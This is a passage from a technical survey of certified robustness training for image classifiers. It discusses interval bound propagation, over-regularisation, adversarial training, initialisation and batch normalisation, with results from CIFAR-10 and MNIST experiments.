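where $L$ is the number of layers, $d_{\min}$ the width of the narrowest hidden layer, and $\tau(d_{\min})$ the tightness of a two-layer network of that width. For a width of 500, this gives 0.056 for two layers, at most about 0.003 for four and at most about 0.0002 for six. Training has to make up for this looseness, so it probably has to constrain a deeper network more.

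The CIFAR-10 results at radius 2/255 are consistent with this. The share of training images that IBP could certify rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell, as described in the first section. When Mao and colleagues instead varied the width of CNN-7 from half to 16 times its normal width, the share kept rising, but by less with each increase. IBP-trained networks can therefore use extra width to fit their training images, but the gains on new images are mostly below one percentage point.

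### Is capacity the bottleneck?

At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, CNN-7 can represent a much better classifier than the one IBP training produces. In *CTBENCH*, IBP certified 55.99 percent of the images with this architecture, while MTL-IBP certified 64.41 percent and also raised natural accuracy from 67.49 to 78.82 percent. Changing the training method thus raised certified accuracy by 8.4 points, compared with 0.3 points from doubling the width under IBP.

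At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy is only 0.13 points, within the variation between runs. Neither a wider network nor a weaker bound clearly improves certified accuracy at this radius, so the comparison doesn't show what limits it. The weaker bound does raise natural accuracy, the accuracy on unperturbed images, by almost six points, which shows that IBP left some of the network's capacity unused even at this radius.

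Results with EDAC also suggest that CNN-7 could be more robust. Trained with EDAC at 8/255, CNN-7 withstood a strong set of attacks on 42.48 percent of the images, while the highest certified accuracy from any method was 35.41 percent. If no stronger attack breaks the EDAC network, CNN-7 can represent a more robust classifier than certified training has produced. A verifier might still be unable to prove that robustness, so the result does not show that CNN-7 could reach a higher certified accuracy.

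In theory, a large enough network can be both accurate and certifiable with IBP. Mao and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Baader, Mirman and Vechev that IBP-certifiable ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Gradient descent may still fail to find such a network, and the result doesn't imply that one exists at a practical size.

If size were the main limit, a larger network should certify many of the images that a smaller one cannot. *CTBENCH* compares CNN-7 with a smaller five-layer network, both trained with IBP on MNIST at radius 0.3. Of 10,000 test digits, the smaller network failed to certify 771 and CNN-7 failed to certify 620. Both failed on 526 digits, compared with about 48 if their failures had been independent. CNN-7 therefore certified 245 digits that the smaller network could not, but failed on 94 that the smaller network certified.

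The training methods also tend to fail on the same images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, all six certified training methods in *CTBENCH* failed on the same 5,206 of 10,000 test images, compared with 766 expected if their failures were independent. At 2/255, all six failed on 2,350 images, compared with an expected 35.

Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically hard, perhaps because they are ambiguous or unlike the training images. Alternatively, the six methods may share a weakness, since all of them rely on interval bounds. Independent failure is also a weak baseline, because almost any set of classifiers will fail more often on some images than on others. The overlap still suggests that a modest increase in network size will not fix most of the failures.

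### Too little data instead of too little capacity

A network can have ample capacity and still fail on new images because it was trained on too few examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) provides evidence for this from 1-Lipschitz networks. When the input to such a network changes, the output moves no further than the input did, usually measured in Euclidean distance. If the true class's score exceeds every other score by $m$, no input change shorter than $m/\sqrt{2}$ can change the predicted class. The network's design guarantees this, so training doesn't have to tighten a bound by shrinking weights or switching off units.

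These networks had enough capacity to fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, but they generalised poorly to new images because they lacked the information needed to be robust on them. Extra training images would supply that information more directly than extra units.

Robust classifiers may need more data than ordinary ones because they can't rely on every useful feature. In the linear example from the second section, training gave zero weight to any feature whose class means were too close together relative to the radius. The classifier had to learn from the remaining features. In photographs, these may be harder to learn than fine texture.

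This result may not carry over to ReLU networks trained with IBP, partly because the perturbations are different. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. A network relying on the Lipschitz guarantee alone would need a score lead of about 2.5 to ensure that none of these changes alters its prediction, although most changes of that length are outside the l-infinity region. A network might fit its training images robustly for short Euclidean changes but be unable to do so for the whole l-infinity region.

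A more important difference is whether the network fits its training images. If its certified accuracy is low even on those images, more images of the same kind are unlikely to help.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues increased the explicit penalty on absolute weights until performance on the training and validation images roughly matched. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they used no explicit penalty for any of the certified training methods, which suggests that the gap in performance was already small. Since no method certified much more than 35 percent of the validation images, certified accuracy on the training images was probably low too. If so, the penalty implicit in the bound, or a failure to optimise the bound, explains the low accuracy better than a shortage of data does.

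At 2/255, every method needed an explicit penalty, so overfitting was a problem and more data might help. Methods whose bounds penalise the weights less generally needed a larger coefficient. IBP needed 0.000001, MTL-IBP three times as much, and PGD, which has no bound to restrain the weights, twenty times as much. SABR is an exception, with the same coefficient as IBP. These settings also reflect a search for the best accuracy, so they measure overfitting only indirectly, but they suggest that a shortage of data matters more as the bound's penalty gets weaker. A direct test would be to train with each bound on a quarter, half and all of the images, and compare certified accuracy on the training images with certified accuracy on new ones.

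## Does training on attacks alone have the same effect?

Training on attacks alone can also switch units off, and at a large perturbation radius it can make a small network give the same answer for every input. Adversarial training computes no bound, so training for robustness must be enough to cause these effects. Using a loose bound adds to the regularisation and can lower accuracy by many points, although a small amount of bound-based training sometimes makes attack-trained networks more robust.

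### What the bound adds

For a linear classifier, the interval bound equals the worst attack, so at a large enough radius both kinds of training reduce every weight to zero. The bound and the worst attack also agree for a single ReLU unit. They differ once several units respond to the same input, because an attacker has to choose one perturbation for all of them, while interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the worst value of each unit separately.

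Suppose one hidden unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.2)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(0.2-x)$, and the margin is the sum of their outputs. The input $x$ is 0, and an attacker can move it by up to 0.5, so each value before the ReLU ranges from −0.3 to 0.7. IBP takes the lowest output of each unit separately, which is 0, and so certifies a margin of 0. But no value of $x$ switches both units off, and the true worst-case margin is 0.4, the same as at $x = 0$. Both units are on at $x = 0$, so attack training raises both biases, while IBP gives them no gradient.

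If the margin is minus the sum of the outputs, IBP uses 0.7 for both outputs and lowers both biases. An attacker can bring only one output to 0.7 at a time, while the other is zero, so attack training lowers only one bias on this input. Attack training still pushes units towards switching off, but less strongly than IBP.

The difference between the loss under attack and the loss from interval bounds is largest before training starts. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) computed the loss on CIFAR-10 for ten random settings of a network's weights. It averaged 2.3034 with no perturbation and 2.3071 under attack at radius 8/255, both close to the 2.3026 of a constant classifier. The loss from interval bounds (the IBP loss) can be enormous at this stage. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues,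 2024) found that for an untrained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, it was more than ten billion times that of shallower networks such as the seven-layer CNN-7.

Training on attacks alone narrows the intervals somewhat. When De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, the IBP loss fell as they used more attack steps, and with PGD it also fell as the radius grew. A larger radius raises the IBP loss of a fixed network, so training must have made these networks less sensitive, perhaps by making their output closer to constant. The intervals were still so wide that IBP certified none of the test images.

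### Collapse to a constant answer

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues reported an early case of collapse in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits at radius 0.3, starting with layers of 2 and 4 filters and a dense layer of 64 units, and repeatedly doubled the size. Small networks classified digits accurately after ordinary training, but after training on PGD attacks they predicted the same class for every digit. With 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 dense units, a network trained on the attacks reached 98.8 percent accuracy on unperturbed digits and 89.3 percent under the strongest attack they tried.

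Mądry and colleagues blamed a lack of capacity. A robust classifier has to keep its decision boundary outside a box around each image, which can require a more complicated boundary than separating the images alone. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, making the layers of a PGD-trained residual network ten times wider raised natural accuracy from 79.4 to 87.3 percent and adversarial accuracy from 43.7 to 45.8 percent.

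Capacity is probably not the whole explanation. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022) describes a small CIFAR-10 network that collapsed under adversarial training at all three learning rates tried, but not under the paper's modified attack training.

Liu and colleagues attribute the effect to optimisation. Deep networks usually start with small weights, which puts them close to the constant classifier that is optimal for a linear model at a large radius. During the first 2,000 training steps of a residual network on CIFAR-10, a larger radius made the gradients smaller and kept the weights closer to their starting values.

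The scaling argument from the second section may explain this. It requires only that margins grow in proportion to the overall scale of the weights, so it applies to true worst-case margins as well as certified ones. An untrained network's margins average about zero because its outputs are unrelated to the labels, and attacks lower them. Shrinking the weights therefore reduces the robust loss until the network learns features that still predict the label under attack. Certified margins are even lower, so the pressure to shrink the weights should be harder to overcome in certified training.

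Dead units can make the trap permanent, because a network can't be trained once all the units in one layer have died. Liu and colleagues write that this usually happens in narrow networks at large radii, though they don't report how many units died.

They also trained small MNIST networks at radius 0.4. Networks with 4 and 8 filters, or 8 and 16, failed to converge at a constant radius but gave competitive results when the radius rose gradually. These networks therefore had enough capacity for a useful robust classifier, though they had only two and four times as many filters as the smallest network in the 2017 experiment. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports a similar problem. Training at large radii from random weights could not lower the loss under attack enough, even on the training images, but starting from weights trained at a smaller radius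 lowered it significantly.

### Unused filters without a bound

Training on attacks can leave much of a network unused even when it succeeds. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST networks used only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer, each with a single nonzero weight. Such a filter rescales each pixel, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU. If the threshold is high enough, an attacker can't change the filter's output by brightening a black background pixel by 0.3.

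This weakens the argument that the bound causes zero filters, which Wong and Kolter made about their own digit network. However, MNIST may be a special case, because most of its pixels are close to black or white, which makes thresholds unusually effective. Not all the weights shrank, either: the second layer was relatively sparse, but its weights covered a wider range than in an ordinary network.

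*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) criticises the advice to increase capacity, arguing that these networks don't use the capacity they already have. But extra filters could help training find a good solution even if the finished network needs few of them. Liu and colleagues note that pruning large robust networks can produce small robust ones, which supports this explanation. Mądry and colleagues tried to build the thresholds and other features into networks by hand, without training on attacks, and a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

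### The norm that attacks penalise

Attack training can reduce a network's sensitivity near the data without penalising every weight. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, start from the fact that a ReLU network is linear in any region where no unit switches on or off. Its slopes there form the Jacobian matrix

$$J(x) = W_N \Phi_{N-1} W_{N-1} \cdots \Phi_1 W_1,$$

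where each diagonal matrix $\Phi$ has a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the output by $J(x)\delta$, so an attacker who wants the largest change can achieve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q = \varepsilon \max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|J(x)v\|_q .$$

The maximum on the right is an operator norm, the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch an input change. If input and output changes are both measured in l-infinity, it is the l-infinity induced norm of $J(x)$. Training against this attack therefore penalises the norm of the whole Jacobian at each training image, instead of the norms of the separate weight matrices.

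Roth and colleagues prove that the attack and the usual iterative method for finding this norm become the same algorithm as the attack's step size tends to infinity. The theorem covers the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms. It assumes that the perturbation region lies inside one linear region and that the attack maximises the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs. The attack in standard adversarial training maximises cross-entropy instead, so the exact equivalence does not apply to it.

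The first assumption means that no perturbation switches a unit on or off. If a linear relaxation can prove this, the relaxation is also exact and penalises the same slopes. IBP can still be loose, as it was for the sum-and-difference network in the first section. Attack training and training with a linear relaxation should therefore have similar effects at small radii, then diverge as the radius grows and units become unstable. The theorem is least accurate at the large radii where over-regularisation is most likely, although Roth and colleagues found that their attack-trained networks stayed nearly linear up to the radius used in training.

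They compared this data-dependent penalty with one that ignores the data and adds up the squared spectral norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. This second penalty restrains the network everywhere, including far from any image. A good robust classifier may need to be nearly flat around the images and change steeply between classes, and the second penalty discourages those steep changes.

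On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues tuned the data-dependent and global penalties so that a seven-layer network trained with either one matched the natural accuracy of adversarial training. The data-dependent penalty made the network about as robust as adversarial training did, and both methods greatly reduced the singular values of the network's Jacobian, which are its stretch factors in different directions. The global penalty barely changed the singular values and improved robustness little. Batch normalisation may partly explain the global penalty's weak effect, because it cancels a uniform shrinking of the weights before it.

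### Rank and robustness in newer networks

Singular values can also indicate how many directions a weight matrix uses. The effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. It equals $k$ when $k$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and approaches 1 when one dominates the sum.

*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) credits Langenberg and colleagues with showing that adversarial training tends to make weight matrices sparse and low-rank. Its own experiments link robustness to higher effective rank in attention and MLP layers, the main components of a transformer. However, those experiments tested networks sampled for high entropy against injected noise, which is usually much easier to withstand than an attack.

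Attack training may lower a network's rank, but the lower rank may not be what makes the network robust. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with stronger weight decay effectively used fewer of their 384 dimensions. They also had more interference between features, which the paper links to adversarial vulnerability. *GRAPE* (2026) uses the effective rank of features from attacked inputs during adversarial training to estimate which blocks of a residual network are under the most capacity pressure, and so to decide where to grow the network.

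### Adding a little of the bound back

The extra pressure from a bound can be useful when the attack is weak. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step in the direction that raises the loss, so it needs much less computation than PGD. Networks trained on it can suffer catastrophic overfitting, in which they stay robust to single-step attacks but suddenly lose almost all their robustness to PGD. Training can make FGSM fail by making the gradient at the original image a poor guide to the rest of the region. This doesn't lower a certified bound, because the bound covers every point in the region.

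De Palma and colleagues tested three ways of adding such a bound: MTL-IBP, which the previous section described, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs. Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the loss under attack and the IBP loss:

$$L_{\text{Exp-IBP}} = L_{\text{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha}\, L_{\text{IBP}}^{\,\alpha},$$

where α sets the strength of the bound. ForwAbs passes the width of the input interval through the absolute weights of every layer, ignores the ReLUs, and adds the resulting output width to the loss.

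On CIFAR-10, a PreActResNet18 trained with FGSM for 30 epochs lost its robustness to PGD about halfway through training at radius 8/255, and by the third epoch at 24/255. All three methods prevented this loss. ForwAbs works even though its penalty doesn't depend on the individual image. This seems to conflict with the weak results of the global spectral penalty, but ForwAbs is used alongside an attack rather than in place of one, and it multiplies the layers' absolute weights together instead of penalising each layer separately. A strong l1 penalty on the weights didn't reduce the IBP loss to a comparable level, so small weights alone don't explain the effect of ForwAbs.

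A longer experiment compared training methods on CNN-7 over 160 epochs. N-FGSM is a version of FGSM with added random noise, and the number after PGD is the number of attack steps. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks, averaged over five runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
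| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

At 8/255, IBP alone was almost eleven points less robust than PGD-10, which suggests that the bound regularised the network too strongly. The size of this gap depends on the training settings, though, since IBP and PGD were almost level at the same radius in *CTBENCH*. At 24/255, IBP was more robust than PGD-10. PGD may have needed more steps to find damaging inputs in such a large region, as going from five steps to ten had added 3.67 points. All the CIFAR-10 results at this radius are also poor, given that a network that always predicted the same class would be right on 10 percent of the images under any attack.

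The benefits depended on the dataset and the strength of the bound. In the 30-epoch experiments with N-FGSM and PreActResNet18, all three methods beat PGD-5 on CIFAR-10 at 24/255, but they lost a lot of robustness at 12/255. De Palma and colleagues had tuned the strength for 24/255 and used it at every radius, so separate tuning could reduce this loss. Tuning for the highest accuracy under AutoAttack also lowered natural accuracy considerably, although at 20/255 on CIFAR-10 a weaker setting reduced catastrophic overfitting with little loss of natural accuracy.

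On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the three methods prevented catastrophic overfitting at 20/255 and above, but greatly reduced average robustness at radii below 24/255. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, N-FGSM avoided catastrophic overfitting without them. ForwAbs improved robustness slightly, while MTL-IBP caused catastrophic overfitting at 12/255. De Palma and colleagues attribute this failure to the extreme sensitivity of the MTL-IBP loss in deeper networks, where interval bounds can become very large.

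## Do a gradual radius, better initialisation and normalisation help?

Increasing the radius gradually, changing the initialisation and adding batch normalisation can all help certified training, mainly by making a good network easier to find. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, normalisation, initialisation and two temporary penalties together lowered the certified error (the share of test images without a proof) from 69.43 to 65.58 percent. But training still ends with the same kind of bound, and most units stay inactive.

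### Raising the radius while changing the loss

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, the conference version of their 2018 paper, train on a mixture of two losses:

$$L = \kappa\, \ell(z, y) + (1-\kappa)\, \ell(\hat z(\varepsilon), y).$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $z$ contains the scores for the unperturbed input. The vector $\hat z(\varepsilon)$ contains the worst scores that interval bound propagation (IBP) allows, which are the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. Training starts as ordinary training, with κ = 1 and ε = 0. Then κ falls linearly to 0.5 or 0 while ε rises linearly to its target.

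For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps. The first 5,000 were ordinary training. Over the next 50,000, they lowered κ and raised the radius ε from zero to a final value ten percent larger than the one used for testing. They found that lowering κ slowly gave higher natural accuracy, and that raising ε slowly was necessary.

The scaling argument from the second section helps to explain why starting at the full radius fails. Let $m$ be the margin on an unperturbed input and $w(\varepsilon)$ the amount by which the bound lowers it. With two classes, shrinking the last layer to zero minimises the mixed loss along that direction if

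$$\mathbb{E}[m] \;\le\; (1-\kappa)\, \mathbb{E}[w(\varepsilon)].$$

An untrained network has margins that average about zero and very wide intervals, so it easily meets this condition and tends towards a constant output. Suppose that after some ordinary training the average margin is 3 and IBP lowers it by 200ε. At a radius of 8/255 the reduction is 6.3, and the certified loss alone would push the network towards zero. At 1/255 it is only 0.8, so the network can keep its features while training tightens the bound. If the factor of 200 has dropped to 80 by the time the radius reaches 8/255, the reduction is 2.5 and the network avoids the collapse. Setting κ to 0.6 at the full radius would also cut the right-hand side to 2.5, which is why mixing in the natural loss stabilises training too.

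A slow schedule requires long training. Gowal and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs to reach a certified error of 67.96 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using an exact solver for the proofs. A run of 350 epochs reached 71.70 percent, but it used much smaller batches and made 350,000 updates instead of 100,000, so the two runs differ in more than length. Zhang and colleagues, who asked Gowal's team about the 67.96 percent result, report that it also needed an extra adversarial loss. Without that loss, the certified error was 72.91 percent.

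Attack-based training can also increase the radius gradually. Liu and colleagues proposed a schedule that repeats this increase periodically. They reported that it gave better results than standard adversarial training and was less sensitive to the learning rate.

### Shifting from one bound to another

CROWN-IBP adds a third changing quantity. It computes one certified margin with IBP and another with a linear relaxation, then trains on a weighted average of the two:

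$$M = (1-\beta)\, M_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\, M_{\text{linear}}.$$

Both margins are proven lower bounds, so their weighted average is one too. Zhang and colleagues usually start with β = 1 and lower it to 0 as the radius rises. They report that pure IBP often diverges because its bounds are very loose early in training, when the linear relaxation is much tighter. If IBP gives a margin of −6 and the relaxation gives 1, a β of 0.9 produces a margin of 0.3, so the early updates can strengthen useful features instead of shrinking them. The schedule ends on IBP to avoid the over-regularisation that they attribute to linear relaxations at large radii.

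Their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 make it possible to separate the effect of the path from that of the final loss. All the networks in this table have the same architecture, and both methods end with pure IBP bounds:

| κ, start → end | IBP, natural error | IBP, certified error | CROWN-IBP, natural error | CROWN-IBP, certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0 | 59.41% | 71.22% | 54.02% | 66.94% |
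| 1 → 0 | 58.43% | 70.81% | 55.27% | 67.76% |
| 1 → 0.5 | 49.01% | 72.68% | 45.47% | 69.55% |

In the top row, both methods finish training with the same loss function, but CROWN-IBP's certified error is 4.3 points lower and its natural error is 5.4 points lower. The early part of training therefore made a large difference, and plain IBP evidently did not find the best network for its own loss.

The starting value of κ matters much less. Changing it from 0 to 1, with the same end value, moves the errors by at most 1.3 points, and in opposite directions for the two methods. The end value has a larger effect because it changes the final loss. Ending at 0.5 instead of 0 lowers natural error by more than nine points and raises certified error by almost two. This is not over-regularisation by the first section's test, because giving the certified loss less weight lowered certified accuracy.

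Zhang and colleagues also varied the length of the ramp and the architecture. IBP failed to converge on some networks when they used short ramps and no natural loss. CROWN-IBP gave lower certified errors than IBP at every ramp length they tried.

However, CROWN-IBP's advantage depends on the rest of the training setup. When Shi and colleagues put batch normalisation after every hidden layer of the seven-layer CNN-7 and trained for 160 epochs, plain IBP had a certified error of 67.01 percent and CROWN-IBP 69.67 percent. They used a version of CROWN-IBP that takes less compute because it bounds the loss directly instead of each margin, and they note that it usually needs a longer schedule.

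### Why the intervals explode at the start

Shi and colleagues traced the need for long schedules to two problems: intervals grow rapidly from layer to layer in an untrained network, and IBP training switches off too many units, as the fourth section described.

For the growth of the intervals, let $\Delta_i$ be the width of a unit's interval before the ReLU in layer $i$, and $\delta_i$ its width after the ReLU. Each unit receives $n_i$ inputs, and the random weights are symmetric about zero. An affine layer multiplies widths by absolute weights, so

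$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i] = n_i\, \mathbb{E}|W_i|\; \mathbb{E}[\delta_{i-1}].$$

The ReLU then halves the expected width. It keeps only the part of an interval that lies above zero. Flipping the signs of a unit's weights gives the mirror image of its interval, which is equally likely, and the parts above zero in the two intervals add up to the full width of one. The expected growth from one layer to the next is therefore

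$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta_{i-1}]} = \frac{n_i}{2}\, \mathbb{E}|W_i| .$$

Xavier initialisation, the usual choice in earlier work, has an average absolute weight of $1/(2\sqrt{n_i})$ in the version that Shi and colleagues analyse. The growth factor is then $\sqrt{n_i}/4$, which is 6 for a layer with 576 inputs per unit and 45.25 for one with 32,768. Multiplying the factors for the six hidden layers of CNN-7 gives roughly 150,000, so an input interval of width 16/255 (a radius of 8/255) would grow to a width of over 9,000.

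Standard initialisations aim to keep ordinary signals at a stable size, but they let IBP's intervals widen. Positive and negative contributions to an ordinary signal partly cancel, so the signal grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. IBP adds absolute values, which can't cancel, so the interval width grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

Shi and colleagues choose the weights so that the expected width stays constant. For normally distributed weights with standard deviation σ, the average absolute weight is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sigma$. Setting the growth factor to 1 gives

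$$\frac{n_i}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\sigma_i = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma_i = \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n_i}.$$

With 32,768 inputs, σ is about 0.000076, some forty times smaller than under Xavier initialisation.

Scaling down the initial weights makes the certified loss start near that of a constant classifier instead of at an enormous value. It doesn't make IBP tighter relative to the network's true output range, as the third section explained. It also shrinks the ordinary signal, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge can harm early training, when the radius is small and the task is close to ordinary classification.

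Batch normalisation also undoes much of the rescaling. Shi and colleagues tracked the logarithm of the growth in interval width from the input to the last layer of a fully normalised CNN-7. In the first epoch it was 16.29 with the usual initialisation and 11.56 with theirs, and by the fourth it was 11.90 and 11.24. If these are natural logarithms, the usual initialisation made the intervals about 110 times wider than with theirs in the first epoch, but only about twice as wide in the fourth.

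Normalisation should cancel the scale of the weights almost completely, so it is surprising that any difference appeared. A possible explanation is that small weights change direction faster. The optimiser, Adam, moves each weight in its first step by about the learning rate, which was 0.0005. That is more than six times the typical initial weight in the layer with 32,768 inputs, so training would have replaced most of that layer's random weights almost immediately.

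### How batch normalisation re-centres the intervals

Batch normalisation acts directly on the imbalance between active and inactive units. Suppose a unit's intervals on three images have centres of −0.9, −0.6 and −0.3 and a half-width of 0.2, so the unit is inactive on all three. Subtracting the average centre of −0.6 moves the centres to −0.3, 0 and 0.3. The unit is then inactive on one image, unstable on another and active on the third, so it can receive a gradient again.

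This subtraction also cancels any bias the preceding layer adds, so IBP training can't switch a unit off by lowering that bias. It can still do so by lowering the shift that batch normalisation learns and applies afterwards. Normalisation therefore makes units less likely to become inactive but doesn't fully prevent it, which fits the fourth section's finding that about three quarters of the units were still inactive.

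Earlier certified networks often had normalisation in only some layers. In CNN-7, for example, the large dense layer before the output had none. Adding normalisation to the convolutional layers alone hardly changed the certified error after 160 epochs, but adding it to the dense layer as well lowered the error by 2.2 points.

The way the software computes the normalisation also matters. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues found two faults in existing implementations. One occurs when a batch is too large for memory, so the program processes it in parts and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. The faulty versions normalised each part by its own mean and standard deviation. The quality of these statistics depends on the batch size, so this lost much of the benefit of a large batch. The corrected version first computes the statistics for the full batch, which requires one extra forward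 pass.

The other fault was that the normalisation statistics could change within a single update. Programs typically used running averages from earlier batches for the attack and the robust loss, but the current batch's statistics for the natural loss. An interval's width depends on the standard deviation that normalisation divides by, so the two losses were effectively computed on different networks. Mao and colleagues say this prevented training on a mixture of the two losses. Their version computes the statistics once from the unperturbed batch and uses them for the attack and both losses.

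With these corrections, IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was higher than Shi and colleagues had reached, by 3.1 points at radius 2/255 and 0.3 points at 8/255. The improvement can't be attributed to the corrections alone, because Mao and colleagues also tuned the settings and used a stronger verifier.

### Two temporary penalties

Initialisation affects only the start of training, so Shi and colleagues add two penalties that act throughout the warm-up. One keeps the intervals narrow. Let $\hat\Delta_i$ be the average interval width in layer $i$ over the current batch, $\hat\Delta_0$ the width at the input, and $m$ the number of hidden layers. The penalty is

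$$L_{\text{tight}} = \frac{1}{\tau m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\!\left(0,\; \tau - \frac{\hat\Delta_0}{\hat\Delta_i}\right).$$

With their tolerance τ of 0.5, a layer adds to the penalty only when its intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input. The penalty has an upper limit, so it barely responds to changes in extremely wide intervals. Narrowing the intervals by one percent changes the penalty 10,000 times less when they are 100,000 times as wide as those at the input than when they are ten times as wide. This may be why the penalty works better after an initialisation that prevents the intervals from exploding at the start.

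The other penalty balances active and inactive units. For each layer, α is the sum of the interval centres of the active units divided by the absolute sum for the inactive ones. The ratio β (unrelated to the β in CROWN-IBP) compares the two groups' contributions to the variance of the centres. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{relu}} = \frac{1}{\tau m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left[ \max\!\big(0, \tau - \min(\alpha_i, 1/\alpha_i)\big) + \max\!\big(0, \tau - \min(\beta_i, 1/\beta_i)\big) \right].$$

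The penalty is zero when both ratios lie between 0.5 and 2, which can happen even if the numbers of active and inactive units differ. For example, a layer with 35 active units centred at 1.2 and 65 inactive ones centred at −0.9 has no penalty, because each active unit contributes more to the ratios than each inactive one.

Training adds both penalties to the certified loss with a weight of $\lambda_0(1 - \varepsilon/\varepsilon_{\text{target}})$. The weight falls to zero as the radius reaches its target. The rest of training uses only the certified loss, so nothing then stops more units from switching off.

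### What each part contributes

Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on CNN-7 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The 70-epoch schedule raises the radius over 20 epochs and the 160-epoch schedule over 80. The table gives the average certified error over five runs:

| Training | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP, no normalisation | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Normalisation in convolutional layers only | 71.12% | 69.21% |
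| Full normalisation | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| Full normalisation, IBP initialisation | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| The same with the width penalty | 68.96% | 66.74% |
| The same with the balance penalty instead | 69.38% | 66.46% |
| Full normalisation, both penalties, usual initialisation | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| All parts together | 68.81% | 65.58% |

Full normalisation accounts for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained over 160 epochs. On its own, the new initialisation made the 160-epoch result slightly worse, but it lowered the error by about 0.8 points when both penalties were present. Shi and colleagues add that it helps more in deeper networks, where the intervals grow much wider.

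The penalties seem to need normalisation. The network without normalisation in the fourth section, which probably had the new initialisation and both penalties, had a certified error of 69.9 percent, no better than plain IBP. Shi and colleagues explain that without normalisation, training can satisfy the width penalty trivially by making all the network's outputs small.

Training for 160 epochs instead of 70 still lowered the full method's error by 3.2 points, but it lowered the error of plain IBP without normalisation by less than 1 point. So the improvements made the extra epochs more useful. The longer schedule extended both the ramp and the phase at full radius, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

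Shi and colleagues reached a certified error of 65.03 percent on CIFAR-10 after 160 epochs in the best of five runs, with an average of 65.58 percent. Earlier IBP and CROWN-IBP results had used 2,000 to 3,200 epochs, and the best of them was 66.62 percent after 2,000. Shi and colleagues estimate that their method took about 2.6 hours on one graphics processor, while the 2,000-epoch method took about 58 processor-hours.

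Much of this saving comes from normalisation. Plain IBP with full normalisation reached 67.01 percent error in 160 epochs, while CROWN-IBP had needed 3,200 epochs to reach 66.94 percent. On TinyImageNet, it reached 82.84 percent in 80 epochs, better than the earlier best of 84.14 percent after 800. The complete method improved this to 82.36 percent.

### A different path to the same loss

A schedule that ends with κ = 0, pure IBP bounds and no temporary penalties doesn't change the final loss function. If training always found the network with the lowest loss, such a schedule would make no difference. Its benefits are therefore evidence that training without it gets stuck, perhaps because units die early and can't recover, rather than evidence that the bound's penalty is too strong.

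The same is largely true of batch normalisation, even though it adds layers to the network. Once training ends, each normalisation layer multiplies and shifts its inputs by fixed numbers. Merging these numbers into the weights and biases of the preceding layer changes neither the network's outputs nor its interval bounds. A network without normalisation can therefore represent the same classifier with the same certified loss, but training did not find one as good. Normalisation might also improve accuracy on new images by adding noise during training, so measuring how much of the gain comes from easier optimisation would require comparing certified losses on the training images.

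A gradual radius, better initialisation and normalisation have not solved the problem of inactive units. All the certified networks in *CTBENCH* use Shi and colleagues' initialisation, normalisation and warm-up penalties, yet Mao and colleagues found that IBP still had difficulty keeping enough units active. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods activated more units at the larger radius, whereas adversarial training did. Mao and colleagues recommend work on better warm-ups, but the fifth section showed that using more units does not necessarily improve accuracy.

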